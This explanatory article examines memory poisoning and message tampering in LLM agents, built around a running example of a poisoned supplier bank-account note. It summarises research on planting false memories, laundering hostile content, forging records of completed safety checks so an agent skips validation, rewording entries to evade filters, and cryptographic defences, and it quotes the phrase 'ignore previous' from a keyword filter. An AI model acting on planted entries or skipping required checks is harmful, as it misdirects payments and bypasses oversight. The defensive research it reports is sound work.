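# Checking agent memory for tampering and validating outputs between AI agents

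## What can go wrong when agents trust stored notes and each other's messages?

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model writes text and also chooses actions, such as opening a web page, querying a database or sending a payment. Ordinary code carries out each action, and the model reads the result before choosing the next. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and that text is lost when the session ends. Developers therefore give agents a memory, a store outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from across steps and sessions.

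In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort the contents of long-term memory into facts about the user or the world, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, which are instructions the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. All three go through the same steps. The agent writes an entry. Later, a search routine retrieves it, usually because it resembles a new request in wording or meaning, and places it in the context window beside that request. The agent then acts based partly on the entry. A developer can add a check at the write, retrieve or act stage.

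Many systems also divide work among several agents. An orchestrator reads the user's request and assigns parts of it to the other agents. A message that passes on a task, a result or a requirement is called a handoff. Handoffs and memory entries share a weakness because a model reads the text without seeing the circumstances in which a person or another program wrote it.

### A payment to the wrong account

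Suppose a company buys paper from a supplier called Halden. An employee asks a research agent to summarise Halden's price list, which is on a public web page. Someone has added a line to the page saying that Halden has changed banks and customers should now pay into an account ending in 4417. The research agent writes its summary and, because new payment details look worth keeping, also saves a note of the account number in shared memory. Three weeks later, another employee asks a payment agent to settle Halden's latest invoice. The payment agent searches the shared memory for Halden, finds the note and sends the money to the wrong account.

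Nothing in the second session looks like an attack. The employee is honest, the request is routine, and the hostile page is not in the payment agent's context. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain, from web page to stored summary to an action weeks later, and points out that a detector confined to one session cannot observe both the page and the action. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the Halden case, in which an email misstates where the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory can store the false preference and apply it to every later invoice.

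Companies already try to plant instructions in assistants' memory, though for fairly mild purposes. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to plant a lasting recommendation. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prewritten request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate, but it reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

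### How false content gets in

Early research assumed that the attacker had a good deal of access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker insert a few entries directly into the memory store, which is plausible where a third party hosts the store or where it draws on pages that anyone can edit. The planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. When a request contained the attacker's trigger phrase, the agents retrieved planted entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time.

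*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't require database access. The attacker is an ordinary user who types queries, and the agent itself writes the false records while answering. On average, the false records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack went on to succeed in 76.8%. The method assumes that users share one memory or that the attacker has hijacked the victim's account.

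Those figures probably overstate the danger to a busy system. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent for medical records. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The rate fell because the legitimate records matched the victim's question better. It rose back to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three. The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack text.

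Attackers can also plant false memories through documents. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, hid invented records of past successes in ordinary-looking project documentation. The agent stored them among its real experiences and later retrieved them for legitimate tasks that resembled them. Agents tend to copy what worked before, so the false records could steer its behaviour until someone purged the memory. The attack needs an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, which many developers would now forbid. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used outside content to make assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store made-up facts about their users.

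Tool results work much like documents. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) note in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an agent can save corrupted tool inputs as part of its regular operation. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes how a malicious page can also reach agents that never opened it, through the summaries, extracted data and subtasks that the first agent passes along. The payment agent in the Halden case is in this position.

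It would be a mistake to picture all of this as commands that a gullible model obeys. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which entries reach memory:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to store something.
- A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, asks the agent to save whatever seems relevant.
- Compaction condenses a long interaction into a summary when the context window fills up or the session ends.
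- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Only an explicit instruction tells the model to write to memory. Through the other channels, the model selects what to store, and it can easily select a plain sentence about a bank account. Dash and colleagues also found that agent systems typically store what the model selects without validating it first.

### Why it stays

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to track what happens to a false entry after it enters an agent's memory. They combined tasks into 155 sequences of sessions, placed hostile text in a single tool result, and then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks, using each of five open-source memory systems. They distinguish persistence, where the agent later retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where it retrieves a newer entry containing the same content, for instance because the agent acted on the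 original and recorded what it did.

With plain, untuned attack text and tasks from a single domain, some form of the attack content entered memory in over 97% of runs on four of the systems. The figure for Mem0 was 61%, perhaps because it uses a language model to extract facts and loses some of the hostile text. Retrieval varied far more. A-MEM, which searches stored session notes, retrieved the content in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti stored it just as reliably but returned it in only 33%, because its search produces short statements of relations and can omit the surrounding text. The agent did what the attacker intended at least once after the first session in 46% of A-MEM runs and 15% of Mem0 runs, so memory design changes the risk by a factor of about three before anyone adds a defence.

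Copies make poisoned memory harder to clean up. Among the A-MEM sessions that retrieved poison, 60% retrieved only the original entry, 8% only later copies, and 32% both. In the 40% of sessions that retrieved a copy, deleting the original just beforehand would still have left a copy in the agent's context.

Yang and colleagues also preloaded the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. All five systems then retrieved the poison less often than on the same tasks without that history, which agrees with what Sunil and colleagues saw. On Letta, the retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack affected no later tasks. On Memora, it affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs contained at least one affected task. The share of affected runs matters more for a payment system, because even one wrong transfer does harm.

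Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory entry into six phases, and the Halden note can pass through all of them. In the *write* phase, the research agent saves the note to memory. In *store*, the system indexes and compresses it, and may merge it with other notes on Halden. If the result is a general lesson about how to pay suppliers, that lesson may rank higher in searches and seem more authoritative than the note. In *retrieve*, the note enters the payment agent's context, and in *execute*, it influences the transfer. In *share and propagate*, it spreads to other agents, users and stores. In *forget and rollback*, someone finds the fraud and tries to remove the note and any summaries, search indexes and copies derived from it.

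### Losing a requirement and tampering with it

Handoffs can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the second employee had written that Halden's invoice should be paid, but only into an account that the finance team has confirmed by phone. The orchestrator condenses this and tells the payment agent to pay Halden's invoice, accidentally dropping the condition. An intruder with access to the message system could deliberately tamper with the message by removing the same condition, and the payment agent would receive exactly the same words.

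Cryptography can expose tampering because the message one agent received differs from the message the other sent. When the orchestrator loses part of the user's request before sending a message, the sent and received versions still match, so only a comparison with the original request will reveal the loss.

Memory can fail in the same two ways. Lin and colleagues describe an unauthorised edit that corrupts a record and an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite a benchmark, PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim with more confidence than the user had.

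The original Halden fraud doesn't fit either description neatly. An outsider set out to deceive, but the research agent recorded what was on the page, and nobody altered a stored note or a message between agents.

### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing 4417 to 4418 in the text gives an entirely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can rewrite both a note and the hash stored beside it can make them match. A plain hash therefore helps only if it is stored where the attacker cannot change it.

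A keyed hash, of which HMAC is the standard form, mixes a secret key into the calculation. Without the key an attacker cannot produce a matching tag. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, a proposed defence for agent memory, attaches to each entry the tag

tag = HMAC(*K*; content ‖ session ‖ time)

where *K* is the secret key and ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. At retrieval the system recomputes the tag and drops any entry that fails to match.

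Everyone who can check an HMAC can also make one, because both operations use the same key. With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key for making signatures and hands out a public key that can only verify them. Ten agents can then verify the research agent's notes without being able to forge one. Hash chains and Merkle logs extend these checks from single entries to whole histories, so they can also reveal deletions. All of these defences depend on a trusted runtime, which is the code and keys that a defence assumes an attacker cannot alter or read.

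Sharma considers two attackers. One can write directly to the database but lacks the key, so the false entry has no valid tag. The other is a legitimate user who enters a falsehood through the normal interface, and the system tags it as genuine. The Halden note resembles the legitimate user's entry, because the research agent is a real component of the company's system and its signature on the note would verify.

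### Four questions about a note

Much confusion about these defences comes from running together four questions that need separate answers.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the Halden note |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the bytes? | A hash kept out of the attacker's reach, an HMAC or a signature | No |
| Who wrote it? | A signature, or an HMAC if only one writer holds the key | The research agent |
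| Where did the content come from? | Provenance: recorded evidence of the writer and the source | A public web page |
| Is it true? | Evidence from outside, such as a call to Halden on a known number | No |

A system that checks only whether the note has been altered and who wrote it will accept the note, and the money will be lost. Microsoft's buttons show that the recorded author of a prompt may not be the source of its words, even in a user's own turn. The prompt arrives through the user's account after the user clicks, but a company's website supplied the text. Lin and colleagues also separate the decision to admit an entry to memory from the factual basis of its contents and from permission to act on it. For example, even a correct account number for Halden would not by itself authorise anyone to pay Halden.

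Computer security has had a rule about the source of data since 1977, when Kenneth Biba proposed a model in which every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, roughly a grade of trust. A program may not modify data above its own level, and data below that level may not influence the program. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a trusted research agent to open a public web page. A looser variant, the low-water-mark policy, is more practical because it lets the agent read the page but then lowers the agent's level to the page's. Everything the agent writes afterwards, including the Halden note, would have the integrity level of a public web page, and the code in front of the payment system could refuse account numbers with that level.

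The hard part is keeping the label attached when a model summarises, rephrases or repeats what it has read. Losing track of an untrusted origin in this way is called laundering. Biba's rule also doesn't check whether information is true. A trusted employee can mistype an account number, and the system distrusts a public web page even when it is accurate.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

The basic measure of danger is the attack success rate, the share of attack trials in which the attacker achieves the aim. It sounds simple, but researchers count different things as success. Dash and colleagues count an attack once the hostile content is in the store, and on that definition report an average of 50% across two agent systems. Yang and colleagues use the term for the session in which the agent first meets the hostile text, and measure later tasks separately. For those later tasks their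 figures obey a simple product:

share of tasks affected = share that retrieve the poison × share of those in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim

For A-MEM this gives 89.84% × 23.39%, or about 21%. Quoting only one factor can make the same system look very exposed or fairly safe. Lin and colleagues' survey includes a clearer example, an attack called InjecMEM that succeeds in 76.6% of the attempts where the agent retrieves the planted entry and 35.6% of all attempts.

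Two more measures describe how much a defence interferes with legitimate work. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes correctly. A false block is a legitimate entry, message or action that a check refuses. Both measures are needed because a defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also stops legitimate work, such as paying invoices.

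This happened in an experiment by Sunil and colleagues. Their filter gave each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and admitted only those that scored high enough. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, the highest score among the 23 candidates was 0.4, and the filter rejected them all. This kept poisoned entries out of memory, but they call the configuration too conservative because it also rejected benign ones.

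Lin and colleagues propose a condition that would catch such a result. Before the test, the evaluator chooses tasks that really depend on memory and fixes a minimum acceptable score, *u*. The defended agent passes only if

utility with memory ≥ *u* > utility with memory switched off

with the same tools available in both cases. They also ask evaluators to report separately how many legitimate writes the system accepts and how many authorised reads succeed. The filter that rejected all 23 entries could not meet this condition, because an agent with an empty store has nothing to gain from having one.

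## Can a poisoned memory be recognised from its text?

The filter that rejected all 23 entries was a content check, meaning it judged each entry mainly by its contents. Content checks are attractive because a developer can put one in front of an existing memory store without changing the rest of the agent. They work best on text that contains an obvious command. The Halden note is hard for any content check to catch because it is just a sentence about a bank account.

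### From keyword lists to model judges

The simplest check is a keyword filter, which compares an entry with a list of suspicious phrases. Sunil and colleagues listed "ignore previous" and also "refer", because their attack was meant to refer questions about one patient to another patient's records. The filter is ordinary code and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. An attacker can avoid it by using words that aren't on the list.

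Entropy and perplexity filters measure how unpredictable a text is. They can catch the strange character strings that some automated attacks produce, but they can miss a poisoned memory about a change of bank because it reads like normal business English.

A semantic anomaly filter turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then rejects entries whose embeddings are far from those already in memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) lists this kind of scoring among the defences at the write stage. A company that buys paper from Halden will already have notes on Halden's prices and invoices, so a planted note about Halden's bank account would hardly stand out. Attackers also have a reason to write entries that resemble existing notes, because most memory systems retrieve entries by the same kind of similarity.

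A model-based checker reads the entry and rates it. In *MemPoison* (2026), the checker receives the candidate entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the existing memory. It returns a risk score, a decision and a brief reason. AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, uses a longer procedure. In its strictest setting, a model marks the entry from 0 to 1 on seven items, with high marks meaning safe. Code rejects the entry at once if the mark for vulnerability, meaning its potential to change the agent's behaviour, is below 0.6. Otherwise the code calculates

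score = 0.6 × average(sensitivity, source trust) + 0.4 × average(contradiction, instruction, verifiability, justification)

and rejects anything below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first one.

Suppose the Halden note gets past the vulnerability test, receives 0 for sensitivity because it replaces payment details, and averages 0.75 on the last four items. If the model treats the public web page as the source, source trust is 0, the score is 0.30 and the code rejects the note. If the model treats the research agent as an internal contact, source trust is 0.8, the score is 0.54 and the note goes to the second model. The wording is the same in both cases, so the result depends on information the text doesn't contain.

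### Trust scores and misplaced confidence

Sunil and colleagues computed their trust score from several checks. A guard model assessed whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer matched the correct one in the dataset. Other checks looked for dangerous code and for phrases that swap one patient for another. When retrieving memories, the system lowered the scores of older entries, dropped any that fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by similarity and trust.

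The researchers tested this with 101 queries that tried to redirect patient identifiers. With GPT-4o-mini, as described above, nothing got into memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter processed 151 candidates and admitted 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82 entries, 54 were poisoned with instructions introduced by "Knowledge:", which was on the researchers' own list of suspicious phrases. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, the recall filter also kept all 82.

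So the same design failed in opposite directions with two different models. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score reflected the model's confidence, and that well-phrased attacks made the model confident. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because a deployed agent would not have a dataset of correct answers to check against.

### When legitimate memories dilute an attack

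In their other experiment, legitimate records gave some protection without a filter. The six records that protected GPT-4o-mini in the test described earlier also protected Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate fell from 52.94% to 0%.

The reasons seem to differ. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records mostly kept the planted text out of the prompt, and the injection succeeded in only about 27% of trials. With Llama, the injection succeeded nearly every time, but the model followed the correct examples. As with GPT-4o-mini, the attack on Llama succeeded more often when more records were retrieved, rising from 0% with three records to 13% with five and 27% with ten. Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

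This dilution depended on the agent's memory search, which ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The poisoned records contained a second patient's number, so they matched the victim's question less closely than genuine records did. An attacker who can write text to fit the question wouldn't have this disadvantage.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested that kind of attacker on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the facts needed for each question in about 50 chat sessions. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer and reused the question's key words. The memory also held roughly 250 genuine exchanges, but a false one ranked first in the search for every question. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A large memory therefore offers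 little protection unless its genuine entries match the question better than the false ones.

### False statements that contain no instruction

Karunanidhi also passed the 360 false exchanges through the content filter in Aegis, the memory system under test, which Karunanidhi's own company develops. The filter has four stages:

1. It enforces limits on size and format.
2. It searches for passwords, card numbers and other secrets.
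3. It applies rules for known injection phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions.
4. It can send the text to a language model for classification.

The filter refused none of them. One of the planted exchanges concerned a user with 20 Spotify playlists and put the number at 15.

The filter did much better on the attacks it was designed for. With all four stages running, it caught 83% of a set of instructions hidden in tool results and flagged 3.5% of a set of harmless sentences seeded with suspicious words. Two competing detectors flagged 43% of those harmless sentences, an error rate that would make a memory system lose many legitimate notes about security. The 83% somewhat overstates the filter's ability to recognise injected instructions, because the injection rules added nothing on that set. The search for secrets accounted for 62 percentage points, since many of the test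 attacks contained strings that looked like passwords.

Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter wouldn't change the result on false statements, because a filter can only detect that 15 is wrong if it has the right number. Comparing a new entry with what is already in memory could partly help. The true number of playlists was in there, so a check for contradictions might have flagged the conflict. But it would not have shown which number was right, and facts do change, as when a supplier switches banks. LongMemEval has a category of questions about updated information, where the agent is supposed to prefer the newer entry.

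Detection can also depend heavily on tone. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested two prompt-injection detectors on hostile emails. One, a prompt telling GPT-5.4-mini to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the emails written as commands but only 6% of those that politely made false claims or requests. The other, a model trained for the purpose, caught none of either kind. *DriftGuard* (2026) mentions two further disguises from recent attacks: records that look like technical facts, and fragments that are harmless individually but harmful when the agent retrieves them together. A filter that checks entries one at a time cannot detect the combination.

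### What the impossibility proof covers

Sharma offers a proof that this kind of filter cannot guarantee an attack success rate below 100%. The proof covers any deterministic filter that admits or rejects a memory entry for a given question based on content alone. It assumes that, for any question and any chosen level of similarity, there is a fluent piece of text whose embedding is at least that similar to the question's. Under this assumption, an attacker with unlimited resources can always find an entry that the filter admits and that leads the agent to the wrong answer.

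In the proof, the attacker starts with fluent text on the same topic as the question, similar enough for the agent to retrieve it, and adds a false claim in plain language. In a long entry, the claim is a small part of the text and barely changes the embedding. The filter can use only the entry and the question, so according to the proof it lets the entry through.

The argument depends more on that last step than on the assumption about embeddings. Taken literally, the theorem is false, because a deterministic filter that rejects everything stops every attack. It makes more sense as a claim about filters that admit ordinary, relevant text, as any useful filter must. For those filters, the argument is hard to refute, because a false sentence about a spending limit can look exactly like a true one.

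The theorem is also about the worst case. A single entry that gets through defeats a guarantee, however many others the filter stops, so the result doesn't describe average performance. As Sharma points out, it doesn't cover defences that use random sampling, and it doesn't rule out checks on who wrote an entry.

Simple filters did little to stop attacks in Sharma's experiment. It combined a keyword list, an entropy measure and a semantic anomaly score, and tested them on 15 scenarios in which an attacker plants a false company policy. With the filters in place, the most direct attack succeeded in 13 scenarios instead of 14. When the attacker wrote fluent policy text designed to avoid the filters, all 15 attacks succeeded.

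Capable model judges do a lot better than this on average. Without a defence, the agents in *When Agents Remember Too Much* stored about 98% of the hostile content and acted on it about 60% of the time. AM-Sentry's strictest checklist let in an average of 15% when GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash applied it, and 77% when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did. Adding a second screen at recall cut the end-to-end attack success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and about 20% for Llama. Answer quality fell only slightly.

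These results don't contradict the theorem, because the attackers didn't know about the checklist, and the checklist considers where an entry came from as well as its content. The results suggest that a good model judge is worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

### Choosing a threshold

Any check that produces a score needs a threshold, and a poor result might only mean that the threshold was badly set. Louck (2026) tested this possibility in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. A model judge rated each memory entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the system blocked entries that reached the threshold. The attacks all laundered the hostile content by presenting it as the agent's own summary, the output of a trusted tool or several entries that seemed to agree. Louck ran 81 attacks and 27 legitimate tasks on three models.

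| Blocking threshold | Legitimate tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

At a threshold of 0, the system blocked every attack and every legitimate task. To complete all the legitimate tasks, it had to let 25.9% of the attacks succeed. No threshold did well at both stopping attacks and allowing legitimate tasks, because the judge gave many laundered attacks the same low scores as legitimate entries. The figures are rough, since there were only 27 legitimate tasks and each is worth almost four percentage points. Louck was also comparing the judge with his own rival defence. Still, the pattern is clear enough that a slightly better threshold would not solve the problem.

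The choice of judge model may matter more than the threshold. A larger test ran both blatant and disguised attacks on eight models, with each model judging its own memory entries. This cut the average attack success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack with no loss of legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped every attack, but its utility fell from 96% to 81%. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing, so it had no protection. Newer models may be better at judging suspicious wording, but they also won't have Halden's real account number to check an entry against.

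### Forged records of safety checks

False entries about an agent's own past show most clearly how a text filter can look perfect and then fail. Agents often keep a log of their decisions so that they don't have to repeat work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such logs called FARMA. In its main example, an agent must validate patient data before importing it into a medical database. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory plants entries recording that another part of the system has already validated this kind of data, then adds more entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. When a real batch arrives, the agent finds what appears to be its own record of completed work and imports the data unchecked, even though nothing has told it to skip the check.

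Karamchandani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the same agent behaved safely with a clean memory. In 50 trials on each of three models, the medical agent skipped validation every time. The attack succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent, perhaps because those agents had other evidence when making decisions. A keyword filter made no difference on any of the three agents. A-MemGuard, a defence that compares entries with each other, also failed completely on the medical agent because the forged entries all agreed.

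They then built a filter called SENTINEL, which has five layers. The first four check for suspicious words, the declared source of an entry and other simple warning signs. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signals of forgery:

- a decision log that comes from an external or unknown source
- a claim to more precedents than the memory contains
- a high density of stock phrases
- an implausible record of perfect success
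- a formulaic opening

Each signal gets a score between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects the entry if the average is above 0.5.

SENTINEL reduced the attack success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 legitimate entries. Almost all of the protection came from the Reasoning Guard. Removing it returned the attack success rate on the medical agent to 100%, while removing any other single layer had no effect.

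However, Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of stock phrases by studying the templates that FARMA uses to write its entries. The test therefore mostly showed that the filter could recognise text it had been designed around, a weakness they acknowledge. In a preliminary trial with paraphrased entries, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection.

A month later, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured the size of the gap in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. They built their own version of the Reasoning Guard and confirmed that it stopped all 180 of the original attacks on each of three models. When they reworded the entries to avoid its signals, the filter no longer reduced the number of successful attacks. On GPT-4o, 295 of 300 attacks succeeded with no defence and 300 of 300 with the filter. The corresponding figures were 294 and 297 on GPT-4o-mini, and 133 and 133 on Llama-3.1-8B.

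The rewording didn't take much skill. Rahman and Kim also had a language model do it automatically, and on every model its first batch of entries contained at least one that both passed the filter and misled the agent.

They suggest that the threat grows as models improve, because the two GPT models picked up the implied message more reliably than the smaller Llama. Three models are not much evidence for a trend, and Louck's results on a different set of attacks suggest the opposite. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 10% of the blatant attacks, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini carried out 54%.

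SENTINEL also interfered with legitimate work. Rahman and Kim gave agents true records of completed safety steps, so that the agents could properly skip those steps the next time. The filter discarded some of these records, and the agents lost 33% of their legitimate skips. When the researchers repeated the test in LangChain, a common framework for building agents, the loss was 50%. The earlier test found no false blocks in 326 entries, but it used different kinds of text. In this test, Rahman and Kim wrote the true records in three styles, and the filter rejected the style that resembled a formal audit log. The loss in a real system would depend on how many of its records are written in that style, as a hospital's might well be.

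Rewriting the list of signals is unlikely to solve this, because an agent that has validated a batch of data will record that the batch passed validation, and a forger will write the same thing. Rahman and Kim also tried an anomaly filter that measured how much an entry's vocabulary overlapped with the agent's ordinary notes. Genuine records scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so some forgeries looked more ordinary than any genuine record. The two differ in whether the validation ran, and Rahman and Kim's proposed defence checks for evidence of that in a separate ledger of executed actions.

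## What do signatures and tamper-evident logs prove about a memory?

Rewording a forged entry can get it past a text filter, but it doesn't help against a signature check, which uses only the entry's bytes, the signature and a key. But as the Halden note showed, a component with a valid key can still sign something false.

### A signed write and a verified read

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a fairly complete version of signed memory. When the research agent saves the Halden note, trusted code assembles a record containing the text, an identifier, the writer, the time and a single-use random number. The record also contains hashes of the source document and the model's prompt, a trust label, and a list of the earlier entries the note draws on. The code signs all these fields together, so nobody can later attribute the text to another writer or change the recorded time without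 invalidating the signature.

The code first has to turn the record into bytes in exactly one way, which is called canonical encoding. Otherwise, two programs might list the same fields in a different order and get different bytes, so a genuine signature would fail verification. Worse, two different records might produce the same bytes, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. Ouyang and Hou use a canonical form of CBOR, a compact binary format. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), another signed memory system, uses canonical JSON.

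When the payment agent later searches for Halden, trusted code handles each result in four steps:

1. It looks up the writer's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
2. It checks that the entry is in the log of committed entries.
3. It looks up the entry's trust label.
4. It places the entry in the prompt between markers that show the label.

If either of the first two steps fails, the code drops the entry before the model sees it. Unsigned entries always fail, including every note the company saved before it introduced signing. Signing those old notes in bulk would give valid signatures to any poisoned ones.

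The signing key has to stay outside the agent, because an agent that can read its own key can be tricked into revealing it. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, a separate component holds the private key, and the agent can only request signatures. This prevents theft of the key, but a hijacked agent can still request a signature on a false note.

### A shared key or one key per writer

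Sharma's HMAC tag is simpler than Ouyang and Hou's record because it covers only the content, session and time, but these fields still need careful encoding. If a program joined them without separators, a note ending in "account 4417" from session 25 would give the same bytes as a note ending in "account 44172" from session 5, and one tag would fit both. Saidi avoids this by giving most fields a fixed length and recording the length of the one that varies.

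The tag also leaves out the writer's name. The server makes every tag with the same key, so a valid tag shows that the entry went through the signing service, and only the session number links the entry to a user. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool for checking machine-learning files, shows a general weakness of shared keys. In its tests, anyone who had the key could replace the original evidence and authenticate the replacement.

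Ouyang and Hou instead give each writer a key pair for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, so an investigator can tell whether the research agent or the payment agent wrote a bad entry. Checking a signature took 81 microseconds in their tests, while Sharma reports under one microsecond for an HMAC check. The difference doesn't matter in practice because a call to a language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

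### Hash chains

Signatures protect individual entries, but they don't reveal that someone has deleted one. A hash chain does, by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry *i* = H(entry *i* ‖ hash of entry *i* − 1)

If someone removes or edits the fifth entry, the sixth no longer matches. An intruder could repair a plain chain by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the system can use a keyed hash, as Rahman and Kim do in their ledger of executed actions, or keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. The copy helps even with a keyed hash, because cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

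Saidi's MutMem uses a chain of signed records to track legitimate changes to a memory's weight. The weight affects how often the agent retrieves the memory, and it rises or falls depending on how useful the memory turns out to be. If the database held only the current weight, nobody could tell an authorised change from tampering. MutMem therefore signs a record of each change, containing the old weight, the new weight and a link to the previous record. The database allows each record only one successor, so the history cannot split into two versions.

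Saidi tested this by altering a link in the chain, a signature, a current weight and a reference to a signing key. The verifier detected all four alterations. Each signed change took about 4.9 milliseconds. A database administrator could still overwrite the records, because the design can reveal tampering but not prevent it.

The main drawback of a chain is that checking it means reading every entry. In Rahman and Kim's tests, this took 1.5 milliseconds for 1,000 entries and 150 milliseconds for 100,000. They suggest saving the last verified point and checking only the entries after it.

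### Merkle logs

A Merkle log arranges the hashes in a tree, so a short proof can show that an entry belongs to a very long log. Suppose the company's memory has eight entries and the Halden note is the third. The code hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, and hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. Hashing these two together gives the root, a single value that depends on every entry.

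To show that the Halden note is in the log, the server sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The payment system then does the following:

1. It hashes the note to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with a root it already trusts.

This is called an inclusion proof. If a single character of the note were different, the result wouldn't match the root. Each level of the tree adds one hash, so for *n* entries the proof contains at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) explains. For a log of a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output.

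A short proof can still be slow to create. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, producing a proof took 16 microseconds for a log of 16 entries and 299 microseconds for one of 256. The time grew eighteenfold, while the depth of the tree, which they give as the reason, only doubled from four levels to eight. Their code probably recalculates most of the tree for every proof, which a system with a million entries would need to avoid.

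A consistency proof shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the newer one, as defined in *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents' actions. Suppose an auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The server now sends h5678, and the auditor combines the two hashes and compares the result with the current root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. When the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree, the proof needs a few more hashes.

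Neither proof shows that everyone is looking at the same log. A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the auditor and one for the payment agent, and each would pass its checks. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a remedy from web security, in which independent cosigners check each new version of a log against the last before signing its root. An agent would accept only roots with those signatures.

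An inclusion proof also doesn't show that a note is current, or that the search returned all the relevant notes. Saidi partly addresses the second gap with a signed receipt that lists the memories a search returned and their order. This receipt would help an investigator work out why the payment agent chose account 4417, but it wouldn't reveal a note the search missed.

### Deletion, old copies and stolen keys

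If the finance team discovers the fraud, it will want to delete the Halden note, but the log is meant to make deletions visible. Ouyang and Hou solve this with a tombstone, a new log entry that names the deleted note and gives the reason. The note's hash stays in the log, but the company doesn't have to keep the text, so it can still erase personal data. The deleted note's signature and inclusion proof also remain valid, so a system must check for a tombstone as well, or it will still accept a copy of the note.

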